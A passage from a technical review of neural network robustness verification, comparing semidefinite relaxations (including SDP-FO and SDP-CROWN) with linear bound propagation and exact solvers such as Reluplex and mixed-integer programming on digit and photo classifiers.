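where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector, and √d appears because there are d input arrows of length at most 1. Hence √S is at most ‖W‖√d. The sum of m values is at most √m times √S, so the bound is at most ‖W‖√(md). For random signs, ‖W‖ is very unlikely to exceed a fixed multiple of √m + √d, and the proposition follows.

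With 500 inputs and 500 neurons, ‖W‖ is typically about 45. The linear bound is then at least 125,000 and the semidefinite bound at most about 22,400. The true maximum is at least about 8,900, because an attacker can match the sign of the sum of each input's weights by setting that input to 1 or −1. As the network grows, the true maximum grows at the same rate as the semidefinite bound, so in this setting the bound overstates it by at most a constant factor.

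The setting favours the semidefinite relaxation, though. The region is centred at zero and there are no biases, so every neuron can switch between active and inactive, and the linear relaxation is loosest for such neurons. In a trained network, many neurons may be unable to switch under small perturbations of an image. The proposition shows how large the advantage can be, but experiments are needed to measure how much of it remains on trained networks.

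### More layers, and why their bounds matter

The same relaxation extends to deeper networks without new ideas. The list now contains the number 1, the inputs and the neurons of every hidden layer, and each layer has its own copy of the three ReLU conditions. Each condition links a neuron only to the layer before it, so no product involves more than two quantities. This avoids the longer products that limited the first certificate to one hidden layer.

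Depth does cause another problem, because each layer's output is the next layer's input, and a long input arrow allows too high an output. For example, a network might apply ReLU twice to a single input x between −1 and 1. The second ReLU changes nothing, and at x = 0 the true output is 0. At that point, both relaxations allow values up to 0.5 after the first ReLU. The linear relaxation still allows only 0.5 after the second, because that neuron's input is never negative. The semidefinite relaxation allows 0.65, because the first layer's arrow can lean away from e, which makes it longer than the value it represents.

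To limit this, Raghunathan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron a lower bound l and an upper bound u, and applied the constraint x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu to the hidden neurons as well as the inputs. In the small example, the first neuron lies between 0 and 1, so its squared length cannot exceed its value, which lowers the bound on the final output from 0.65 to 0.60. The constraint is redundant in the real network, where the limits already follow from the inputs, and is useful only because the relaxation has lost some of that information.

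The second certificate uses limits from interval arithmetic, which bounds each neuron separately. The upper limit of a neuron's weighted sum uses the previous layer's upper limits where the weights are positive and its lower limits where they are negative. The lower limit uses the opposite choices, and applying ReLU to both gives the limits on the neuron's output. These limits are crude, but removing the constraints they place on hidden layers raised the certified error on the trained networks above 90%.

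Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, call tight intermediate bounds critical for semidefinite relaxations of deep networks. They add that deriving these bounds with semidefinite programs takes too much computation, because every hidden neuron would need its own programs. In practice the bounds therefore come from a faster method, and some of its looseness carries over to the final certificate.

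### When the relaxation is exact

If the best matrix P has rank one, it describes a real state of the network, and the bound equals the true maximum. Several researchers have looked for conditions that guarantee this.

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied a modified attack problem, which is to find the smallest change to the input, measured by its ℓ2 length, that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target. Zhang proved that the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under certain conditions. It is most likely to be inexact at intermediate values of ρ.

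A single neuron with original input −1 and target output 1 gives an example of such a failure. The relaxation is loose when ρ is at least 0.5 and below 1. For ρ = 0.6, the output must reach 0.4. The smallest input change that achieves this is 1.4, but the relaxation gives about 1.386.

In tests on handwritten digits, Zhang found that the relaxation of this modified problem was exact in every case for the first layer of a convolutional network, and in none for two or more layers. The explanation uses the same double-ReLU network as above. With one layer, the final arrow must lie within a ball around the target, and the ball's nearest point to the origin lies along e. With two layers, a hyperboloid replaces the ball, and an arrow that leans away from e can do nearly as well or better.

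The title of Zhang's paper may suggest a stronger result for robustness certificates than the paper contains. An attacker only needs some wrong class to score higher than the correct one, not to hit a target output, and this corresponds to letting ρ grow without limit. Zhang reports that the relaxation is often loose for this original problem. The two-neuron network, which has only one hidden layer, is consistent with this.

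Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, studied the maximum output over a fixed region, which is closer to a certificate. For one neuron whose input lies in an interval, they proved that the relaxation is exact if the sum of the interval's midpoint and the neuron's bias is not negative. The same condition works for a whole layer over a box of inputs if each neuron has a single input that it shares with no other neuron, because the problem then separates into single neurons.

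They also state that the relaxation is always exact for one hidden layer when the inputs form an ℓ2 ball, but this cannot be true in general. With one input, the ball is an interval. If the interval runs from −1.5 to −0.5 and the input passes through a single ReLU without a bias, the true output is always 0. But the relaxation permits an arrow with value −0.875 and length 1, which allows an output of (−0.875 + 1)/2 = 0.0625. The proof treats certain coefficients as constants, although they change with the arrows. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) proves exactness when the ball is centred at zero and ReLU applies directly to its coordinates. The counterexample does not affect this narrower result.

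A larger semidefinite program can close more gaps. In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) use products of up to four variables, instead of two. They first use simple bounds to identify and remove neurons that are always active or always inactive. Their relaxation is then exact if each remaining neuron shares inputs with at most one other, the shared inputs affect both neurons through a single weighted sum, and some technical conditions hold. This theorem does not cover the two-neuron example because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are independent combinations of the shared inputs. Azuma and colleagues leave such cases open. The theorem also does not cover the networks in the 2018 experiments, because nearly every neuron in an ordinary fully connected layer shares inputs with every other.

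Another approach is to add constraints that the original relaxation omitted. For a ReLU with input x and output z, both z and z − x are non-negative, so the product of any two such quantities from different neurons must be non-negative too. In the false optimum of the two-neuron example, (z₁ − x₁ − x₂)(z₂ − x₁ + x₂) equals about −0.21ε². Requiring this product to be non-negative rules out that solution and lowers the bound below 2.41ε.

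*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) takes this idea to its limit. If P must be a sum of matrices, each formed by multiplying a non-negative vector by its transpose, the formulation describes the network exactly. The problem is then convex but still intractable, because checking whether a matrix has this form is NP-hard. Requiring only that P have no negative entries and no negative eigenvalues gives a tractable approximation. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) compared this approximation with the 2018 relaxation on 100 ReLU networks. The 2018 bounds left significant gaps, while the stricter version matched the exact answer in 95% of instances. This suggests that much of the looseness came from the missing constraints rather than from semidefinite programming itself. However, the networks had to be small enough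 for an exact solver to handle.

One can also add constraints only where a solution needs them. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) solves the relaxation repeatedly and adds cuts each time, closing the gap as the cuts accumulate. Each cut makes the next program take more computation to solve.

### Results on three networks

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the 2018 relaxation on three networks that classify handwritten digits. Two had one hidden layer of 500 neurons. They had trained one of these with their first certificate, and Wong and Kolter had trained the other with the linear bound. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained adversarially against PGD, which provides no certificate. They trained it at ε = 0.3 but certified it at ε = 0.1.

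All figures below are error rates at ε = 0.1 on the same 1,000 random test images. For the three bounds, they are certified errors.

| Network | Error under PGD | Second semidefinite bound | Linear bound | First certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the first certificate | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Trained with the linear bound | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Trained against PGD | 9% | 18% | 100% | – |

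The new bound was the lowest on every network. It improved on the bound that each of the first two networks was trained to minimise, from 35% to 20% on the first and from 22% to 20% on the second. On the first network, the gap between the attack and the certificate shrank from 20 percentage points to 5.

The third row mattered most for the paper's purpose. Adversarial training had produced networks that resisted every known attack, but researchers had certified such networks only against smaller perturbations, such as ε = 0.05. Here the semidefinite bound proved that, for 82% of the images, no attack within ε = 0.1 could succeed. Tjeng and Tedrake obtained comparable certificates at about the same time with an exact method.

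The linear bound's 100% on this network would probably have been lower with tighter limits on the hidden neurons. Both relaxations used limits from interval arithmetic, which makes the comparison between them fair but handicaps the linear method, because a linear verifier is fast enough to compute tighter limits layer by layer. This handicap does not apply to the two networks with one hidden layer, where interval arithmetic gives the exact range of every neuron's input. The linear bound's 97% on the first network is therefore due to the relaxation itself.

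The table's figures come from a sample of 1,000 images, so a certified error of 20% has a sampling uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. The figures for the linearly trained network also differ somewhat from those in the earlier exchange with Wong and Kolter, so comparing numbers within this table is safer than comparing them with the earlier ones.

On the network trained against PGD, about 9% of the images were neither certified nor successfully attacked. Raghunathan and colleagues measured how far ahead the correct class remained after the PGD attack, and found an average lead of 4.5 on certified images and 1.2 on uncertified ones. Many uncertified images were close to being misclassified, and a stronger attack might have succeeded on some of them. The measurement does not show how many, so the true error on this sample could be anywhere between 9% and 18%.

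On a four-core processor, the semidefinite bound took about 25 minutes per image, compared with about 5 minutes for the linear one. At that rate, the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images would take about 174 days for a single network. Unlike the programs of the first certificate, the new ones must be solved again for each image, because the limits l and u depend on the image.

The bound was also too slow to use as a training objective. For the same reason, Raghunathan and colleagues kept to fully connected networks. In principle, one can write a convolutional network as a large fully connected one and apply the same relaxation, but the solvers available in 2018 could not handle programs of that size. The researchers hoped that solvers built for the structure of these problems could, and *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*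 (2020) introduced one such solver.

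## Making semidefinite bounds work on larger networks

The 2018 relaxation needs a matrix with one row for each input and hidden neuron. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, point out that a digit classifier with only 200 hidden neurons needs a matrix with about a million entries, which is close to the limit of leading solvers such as MOSEK. For n neurons, the worst-case time of these general-purpose solvers grows as n⁶ and their memory as n⁴. A network with 10,000 neurons would need roughly 10 petabytes of memory.

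Solvers that exploit the problem's structure are faster, but *SDP-CROWN* still gives their running time as about n³. The 2018 experiments took 25 minutes per image with up to 1,285 rows. If running time grows as n³, a network with 65,000 neurons would take about six years per image. Standard solvers can also fail for numerical reasons, which *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) examines.

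### A solver that avoids the matrix

In 2020 Sumanth Dathathri and ten others, including Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, found a way to optimise the bound without storing the matrix. Most of the team worked at DeepMind and Google. Their paper, *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, calls the method SDP-FO. "FO" stands for "first-order", because the method uses only gradients, whereas interior-point solvers also use second derivatives.

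Like the first certificate, SDP-FO works on the dual problem, where any choice of the variables gives a valid bound. The two-input network from the previous sections shows why. Its hidden neurons are z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its inputs lie between −1 and 1. Consider the expression

z₁ + z₂ + μ[z₁(x₁ + x₂ − z₁) + z₂(x₁ − x₂ − z₂)] + (μ/2 + δ)(1 − x₁²) + (μ/2)(1 − x₂²),

where μ and δ are any positive numbers. In the real network the square bracket is 0 and the last two terms cannot be negative, so the expression is never below the output z₁ + z₂. Its maximum is therefore an upper bound on the output, even if we let the x's and z's be any real numbers. The expression is quadratic, so we can work out that maximum directly:

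μ + 1/(2μ) + δ + 1/(4δ).

With μ = δ = 1, the bound is 2.75, which improves on the linear relaxation's bound of 3. Changing μ to 0.71 and δ to 0.5 lowers it to 2.41, the value of the semidefinite program.

In a larger network every constraint has its own multiplier, and the maximum is harder to find. Dathathri and colleagues first rescale all N inputs and neurons to lie between −1 and 1. They then collect the coefficients of the quadratic expression in a constant c and a matrix M, both of which depend on the multipliers. For any numbers a₀, …, a_N ≥ 0, the largest margin is at most

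c + ½[a₀ + … + a_N + (N + 1) · λ⁺(M − diag(a))],

where λ⁺ is again the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if that is negative. Apart from the constants, this is the dual of the first certificate. There, the weights alone determined M, and the a's were the only dual variables. Here the optimiser adjusts the multipliers as well.

The Lanczos algorithm, which the first certificate also used, needs only products of M with vectors. M contains the weights that connect neighbouring layers, so each product amounts to passing a vector forward and backward through the network. Machine-learning software already does this efficiently on graphics processors, including for convolutional layers. Memory use grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

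Lanczos only approximates the eigenvalue, and an estimate that is too low would make the bound invalid. Dathathri and colleagues therefore recalculated the eigenvalue with a standard non-iterative method for every bound they reported. This check took about 5 minutes on a large convolutional network, while Lanczos took a fraction of a second. The check uses the full matrix, so the memory saving applies only to the search for a good bound. They acknowledged that the check might be impossible on much larger networks, and suggested using high-confidence limits on the Lanczos error instead.

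### Results on networks not trained for verification

The table below covers four of the networks, none of which was trained to be easier to verify. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies, which equals 100% minus the certified error. Verified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under the PGD attack.

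| Network | Neurons (approx.) | ε | Accuracy under PGD | Verified by SDP-FO | Verified by linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1,000 | 0.1 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| Digits, convolutional | 10,000 | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| Photographs, smaller convolutional | 10,000 | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| Photographs, larger convolutional | 20,000 | 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

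The first row is the PGD-trained network from the 2018 paper, for which Raghunathan and colleagues had certified 82% of images. SDP-FO did not itself tighten the relaxation, and with the same interval limits on the hidden neurons as in 2018, it verified 83.0%. Limits from CROWN, the bound propagation method that Marabou also uses, raised this to 91.2%. On ten test images, SDP-FO's bound was on average 0.10 above the exact optimum of the semidefinite program, while that optimum was 0.80 above the margin found by the attack. Most of the gap between SDP-FO's bound and the attack's margin therefore came from the relaxation.

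On the larger photograph network, accuracy under attack was 31 percentage points higher than verified accuracy. Dathathri and colleagues report that this gap widened further in preliminary tests on bigger networks. It also widens with larger perturbations. On a digit network trained and tested at ε = 0.3, accuracy under attack was 80.0%, but verified accuracy was only 43.4%. SDP-FO can run on networks of almost any size, but its bounds eventually become too loose to be useful.

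It was also slow. On one graphics processor, a query took up to 15 minutes for a fully connected network and up to 3 hours for a convolutional one.

The dual accepts quadratic objectives as well as linear ones, and one experiment used this to verify a decoder, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image of a digit. The property was that the squared difference between the decoder's output and the original image stayed below a limit. Linear and mixed-integer programs cannot express a squared difference without a further relaxation. SDP-FO verified the decoder for perturbations roughly 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could, in under 7 hours per query.

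### SDP-CROWN: a ball instead of a box

Later work at the University of Illinois focused on ℓ2 perturbations, for which linear methods are particularly loose. Chiu and Zhang kept the semidefinite relaxation but stored the arrows themselves instead of the matrix of their dot products. They gave each arrow at most 10 coordinates, so the number of unknowns grew in proportion to n rather than n². This made the problem nonconvex, but the dual still provides a valid bound. On one adversarially trained network, they certified 76.2% of images, where attacks had shown that at most 77.4% could be certified. Methods based on the linear relaxation certified 20.9%, or 67.2% with branch and bound. The computation still grew roughly as the cube of the network's size, which ruled out networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

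In 2025 Chiu and Zhang took a different approach in *SDP-CROWN*, written with Hao Chen and CROWN co-author Huan Zhang. They used semidefinite programming to derive a tighter linear bound, then inserted that bound into ordinary bound propagation.

Bound propagation replaces each layer of ReLUs with a linear function that has a slope for every neuron and a single constant offset. A version called α-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient steps. Its linear bounds must hold over every neuron's full range at once, so they cover a box of possible values. An ℓ2 limit describes a ball, and the smallest box around a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners √n·ρ from the centre. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the corners are 28 times as far from the centre as the largest allowed perturbation.

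SDP-CROWN takes the slopes from α-CROWN and recomputes the offset for the ball. Let x be the list of inputs to one layer's ReLUs, and suppose x lies within ℓ2 distance ρ of a centre x̂. The paper's main theorem, Theorem 4.1, gives a lower bound on any weighted sum of the ReLUs:

cᵀReLU(x) ≥ gᵀx + h,

h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ],

φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0).

Here c is the vector of weights in the sum, g is the vector of slopes, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The bound is valid for any slopes and any λ > 0, so λ is the only new parameter in each layer. A full semidefinite method would need about n² parameters for a layer of n neurons.

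The published proof uses a semidefinite relaxation and its dual, but a shorter proof gives the same formula. Adding (λ/2)(‖x − x̂‖² − ρ²) to the difference cᵀReLU(x) − gᵀx gives an expression that is never above the difference inside the ball, because the added term is never positive there. Apart from a constant, this expression is a sum with one term per neuron, and each term is one parabola for positive xᵢ and another for negative xᵢ. The minimum of the i-th term is −φᵢ²/(2λ). Adding these minimums and the constant gives h.

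For a ball centred at zero, the best λ gives an offset of −ρ times the Euclidean length of the negative part of g. The box gives −ρ times the sum of the absolute values of g's negative entries. That sum can be up to √n times the length, and the two are equal when only one entry is negative, so the offset improves by a factor between 1 and √n.

Suppose, for example, that the output is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and that (x₁, x₂) lies within distance 1 of the origin. The lines for the box give an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, which reaches 1.71 inside the ball. The new offset lowers the bound to (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.71, which reaches 1.41, the true maximum of the output.

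The theorem requires a ball at every layer. SDP-CROWN computes these balls by multiplying the radius by the norm of each weight matrix in turn. The ball stays small only if these norms are small, so Chiu and co-authors retrained all their test networks to have a small Lipschitz constant.

### A network with 65,000 neurons

Their largest network classified CIFAR-10 photographs and had about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million weights and biases. The attacker could change an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 8/255, enough to shift one colour value by 8 of its 255 brightness steps or all 3,072 values by about a seventh of a step each.

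| Method | Verified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s per image |
| β-CROWN (with branch and bound) | 5.0% | 289 s per image |
| Product of the layers' norms | 47.5% | 1.2 s in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s per image |
| Upper limit from PGD | 72.5% | – |

The plain Lipschitz bound in the third row beat α-CROWN by 45 points, largely because training had made the layers' norms small. SDP-CROWN's 16-point gain over the Lipschitz bound is therefore a fairer measure of the new method than its 61-point lead over α-CROWN.

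The paper describes SDP-CROWN's tightness as close to that of full semidefinite methods, but its only direct comparison does not support this. On a digit network with 994 neurons, SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% of images in 2.5 seconds each, while the low-rank method of Chiu and Zhang verified 53% in about 20 minutes each. Attacks showed that at most 54% could be verified. The 53% may be slightly too high, because a follow-up paper puts that upper limit at 50.5% for what appears to be the same network, images and perturbation size, but SDP-CROWN still verified far fewer images.

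### Keeping the shape of the region

The follow-up by Chiu and colleagues, affine-image SDP-CROWN, addresses two causes of this looseness. One, which they call geometric loss, arises because a weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN has to enclose that ellipsoid in a larger ball or an ellipsoid aligned with the axes. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) turns a disc of radius 1 into a tilted ellipse with half-widths of 1.62 and 0.62. The smallest disc that encloses this ellipse is 2.6 times as wide as the ellipse in its narrow direction, and the excess can build up over several layers.

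The other cause is functional loss. SDP-CROWN reuses slopes designed for a box, which may be poor for the smaller region. The new version optimises the slopes together with the offset.

It also keeps the tilted ellipsoid, by describing it as the image of the previous layer's region under the weight matrix. An exact treatment would bring back a large semidefinite constraint, which requires a number σ to be at least the largest eigenvalue of a dense matrix built from the weights. Chiu and colleagues instead choose σ using Gershgorin's theorem. They total each row of the matrix by adding its diagonal entry to the absolute values of its other entries. The largest total is at least the largest eigenvalue, so they can safely use it as σ. Adjustable scaling factors make the estimate tighter. In a convolutional layer, most entries are zero because two inputs interact only if they fall within the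 same small window, so a graphics processor can compute the totals quickly.

Chiu and colleagues tested this on five networks without Lipschitz training, where the product of the layers' norms ranged from 325 to 1,132. The plain Lipschitz bound certified nothing on any of them. The table compares the new method with the best result among the earlier verifiers they ran.

| Network and training | ℓ2 limit | Upper limit from PGD | Best earlier verifier | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | With branch and bound |
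|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 0.15 | 98% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| Digits, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| Photographs, ordinary | 8/255 | 75.5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial | 32/255 | 63.5% | 13.5% | 39.5% | 49% |
| Photographs, adversarial with larger perturbations | 32/255 | 53% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

The gains range from 17 to 57.5 percentage points without branch and bound, and from 27 to 63.5 with it. Average times ranged from 4 to 25 seconds per image without branch and bound, and from 7 to 49 seconds with it. To save time, the program optimises the ellipsoid's multipliers once, before the first split, and reuses them in every subproblem.

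These results remove the main reservation about the 2025 paper, that its method worked well only on networks trained to suit it. But all five networks have fewer than 10,000 neurons. On the network with 65,000 neurons, which had Lipschitz training, verified accuracy rose from 63.5% to 66.5%, and to 70.5% with branch and bound. Chiu and colleagues did not use the tilted ellipsoids there because the simple ball was already nearly tight, so the 3-point gain before branch and bound probably comes from the better slopes. The method has not been tested on a network that is both large and trained without regard to its Lipschitz constant.

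### Perturbations limited per pixel

Both versions of SDP-CROWN were tested on ℓ2 perturbations, while the Stanford papers and the 2020 solver used ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ limit already describes a box, so bound propagation loses nothing by enclosing the input region in one, and the factor of √n disappears at the input. Bound propagation also scales well to large networks, which is why many highly ranked tools in the annual competition rely on it.

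A semidefinite bound can still be tighter within a box, as in the two-input network, where it is 2.41 rather than 3. In larger networks, though, many quick splits with loose bounds have so far done better than one slow, tight bound. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced β-CROWN, which extends bound propagation with a multiplier for each split neuron and processes large batches of subproblems on a graphics processor. In its tests on seven of the convolutional networks from the 2020 paper, one for digits and six for photographs, β-CROWN was about a thousand times as fast as SDP-FO and had higher verified accuracy on average.

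The comparison is imperfect. The β-CROWN team estimated that running SDP-FO on their 200 test images would take 5,400 hours of GPU time, so they used SDP-FO's published figures, which came from a different number of images. Small differences in accuracy therefore mean little, but the mismatch in images cannot explain a thousandfold difference in speed.

Chiu and colleagues have since extended the affine-image theorem to ℓ∞. Their ℓ2 formula depends only on the largest row total, whereas the ℓ∞ formula adds the totals for all inputs. They report no ℓ∞ experiments, so it is unknown whether the new bound would beat β-CROWN on the kind of perturbation the Stanford groups studied.

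## Does a verifier need to settle every query?

The semidefinite bound for the two-neuron network is 2.41, and more computing time doesn't lower it, so it can't prove, as an exact verifier can, that the output stays below 2.2. The Reluplex group was willing to run long searches for such answers. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang doubted that the searches would finish in a useful time on the networks they cared about.

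### What a failed bound leaves open

A positive upper bound leaves a query undecided, while an exact solver that finishes returns a proof or a counterexample. Engineers can confirm a counterexample by running it through the network, and they can add it to the training data.

How much an undecided query matters depends on what the user wants to know. Raghunathan and colleagues reported error rates over many images and counted every undecided image as an error, which raises the certified error rate but keeps it a valid upper bound. Someone who has to show that a collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" on a collision course may have only a few queries, and each undecided one leaves a safety property unproved.

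Researchers working on exact verification wrote little against sound relaxations. Katz and colleagues criticised earlier methods that gained speed by giving up soundness. One of these methods replaced the infinite set of inputs around an image with a finite set of points, so its result depended on the assumption that the network behaved correctly between those points. When they later surveyed the field, they listed the first semidefinite certificate among attempts to train networks that are correct by construction, not among verifiers. Wu and colleagues describe bound propagation as a "stand-alone, incomplete" procedure when a user runs it alone, and they made it a routine step in Marabou's search.

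Raghunathan and colleagues, who took the semidefinite approach, objected that Reluplex was slow. In January 2018, they wrote that it took hours per example on networks with "a few hundred hidden units". In November, they described the networks as having around 100 hidden units. Both papers cite the same two Reluplex studies, one on aircraft networks with 300 hidden neurons and one on digit networks with fewer than 100, so the two descriptions probably rest on the same evidence.

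The objection is hard to answer for training. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so one pass at an hour per image would take almost seven years, and training needs many passes. The remaining case is a finished network, which a verifier has to check only once.

An exact solver with a time limit can leave some queries undecided. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier then behaves like an incomplete one, except that users can settle more queries by allowing more time. A mixed-integer solver that stops early also returns a valid upper bound, which falls toward the true maximum as the search continues. Dual methods for convex relaxations can also stop early with a valid bound, but that bound approaches the optimum of the relaxation, which may lie well above the true maximum.

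### Measuring an attack and a defence with Reluplex

Some questions need an exact answer. Suppose an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.04 from an image, and a relaxation proves that there is none within 0.02. The attack may have missed a closer example, or the bound may be loose. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill (2017) used Reluplex to find the closest adversarial example and so measure how well an attack and a defence worked.

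The experiment used two small digit classifiers, each with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. One had ordinary training and reached 97% accuracy, while the other had adversarial training. Each search was for a change to a test image that would make the network classify it as a particular wrong digit. With ten images and nine wrong digits for each, there were 90 searches per network. Running them all with both the ℓ∞ distance and the ℓ1 distance (the sum of all the pixel changes) brought the total to 360.

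Each search began with an adversarial example from the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative method that looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. The closest adversarial example had to lie between distance 0 and the distance of this one. Reluplex then narrowed that range by binary search until it was less than 0.001 wide.

Reluplex had no built-in ℓ1 distance, so the team wrote |x| as ReLU(2x) − x. This added one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels and slowed the searches. The distances below are averages over the searches that finished.

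| Network and distance | Searches finished | Distance found by the attack | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

The attack did well on average: leaving aside the row with only six finished searches, the closest example was about 12% closer than the attack's for ℓ∞ and 6% closer for ℓ1. In many cases, though, it was 30% or 40% closer, because gradient descent had stopped at a local minimum. When the team started the attack a small step towards the closest example, it found that example, but random steps hardly helped.

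Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 ℓ∞ searches that had finished on both networks to judge the defence. Adversarial training raised the average distance to the closest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. This result holds against every possible attack on those images, which no experiment with PGD could have shown. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the defence reduced the distance, by about 13% on average.

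The study is small, and the choice of searches may make the defence look more effective than it is. Reluplex finished fewer than half of the ℓ∞ searches on the ordinary network, and these were the ones with nearby adversarial examples. If we include the unfinished searches and use the closest example found before time ran out, the average distances are 0.061 and 0.203, a factor of 3.3. The distances from unfinished searches are not proven minimums, so the true factor over all 90 searches could be higher or lower.

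Carlini and colleagues called certified defences an "extremely important direction of research", but objected that these defences worked only on small networks and datasets. They admitted that their own proofs had the same limitation. In favour of the exact approach, they argued that a defence like adversarial training can itself be used on large networks, so a proof on a small network gives some confidence in the defence at full size. They also argued that a defence that fails on a small problem will probably fail on a large one. This second argument is stronger, because a defence that succeeds on 100 neurons and ten images could still fail on a realistic network.

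### Certified errors of 30% and 20% on one network

Raghunathan and colleagues trained a digit network with their first certificate. On that network, the exact mixed-integer solver of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake gave an upper bound of 30.81% on the error, which was looser than the 20% from the second semidefinite relaxation.

That word is misleading because the mixed-integer encoding describes the network exactly. The gap between the lower bound of 14.36% and the upper bound comes entirely from images on which Tjeng and colleagues' solver ran out of time.

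If no more than about 20% of the images are vulnerable, as the semidefinite result indicates, then roughly two thirds of the images on which the solver ran out of time were safe. The 20% comes from a sample, but sampling error is too small to change the two-thirds estimate much.

The relaxation also ran longer, taking about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor. The exact solver ran on eight cores with a 20-minute limit and took 5.2 minutes on average. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the relaxation would do better if both had the same time. However, a few more minutes might not have been enough for the exact solver, since the number of cases can grow exponentially.

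This network was unusually hard for its size. Before searching, the solver computes bounds that fix the state of some neurons and rule out some of the nine wrong labels. What remains largely determines the time, as these averages per image at ε = 0.1 show:

| Network and training | ReLUs | ReLUs that might switch | Labels ruled out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, against PGD | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
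| Convolutional, linear bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Convolutional, against PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Larger convolutional, linear bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Fully connected, first semidefinite certificate | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The solver took about a seventh as long on the network with 48,064 ReLUs as on the one with 500. The two networks had similar numbers of ReLUs that might switch between active and inactive, but the solver couldn't rule out any labels in advance on the smaller one.

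Tjeng and colleagues settled all 10,000 test images on several networks, which gives the exact worst-case error. One of these was a convolutional network trained with the linear bound for ε = 0.4. The PGD attack had shown that its error was at least 39.2%, and the linear bound had shown that it was at most 62.5%, but it was unclear how much of that 23-point gap was due to each method. The exact error was 49.0%, so the attack had missed about a fifth of the vulnerable images and the bound had failed to certify more than a quarter of the safe ones.

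These results also show how much of the slowness of verification in 2017 came from the tools. Tjeng and colleagues' solver uses separate lower and upper bounds for each neuron. Replacing them with a single symmetric bound, which several earlier mixed-integer verifiers had used, raised the average time on one network from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds. Ignoring the restriction to a small region while computing the bounds raised it from 3.5 seconds to 58 seconds. On the task of finding the closest adversarial example, their solver was between a hundred and a thousand times as fast as Reluplex. The times for Reluplex came from another group's paper, but differences in hardware are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

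In their November 2018 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues wrote that Tjeng and Tedrake had "impressively scaled up exact verification", and applied the complaint about hours per example only to earlier work.

### What each answer cost

Time per image can be misleading because the first semidefinite certificate needs nearly all its computation only once per network, while the other methods start again with every query. The last column of the table therefore gives the time for all 10,000 MNIST test images, processed one after another.

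| Method | Network | Time per query or image | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Aircraft, 300 neurons | 2 to 93 s | – |
| Mixed-integer solver | Digits, 400 neurons, trained against PGD | 3.7 s | 10 hours |
| Mixed-integer solver | Digits, 500 neurons, trained with the first certificate | 312 s, with a limit of 1,200 s | 36 days |
| First semidefinite certificate | Digits, 500 neurons | Almost none | 8 hours |
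| Second semidefinite relaxation | Digits, 350 or 500 neurons | 25 min | 174 days |
| Linear relaxation, general solver | Digits, 350 or 500 neurons | 5 min | 35 days |

The machines and networks differ, so only large differences in running time are meaningful. Even so, exact methods were not consistently slower than relaxations in the table. The tighter semidefinite relaxation was the slowest method for a full test set, and exact search was fast where few neurons could switch. The running time of exact search was hard to predict from network size.

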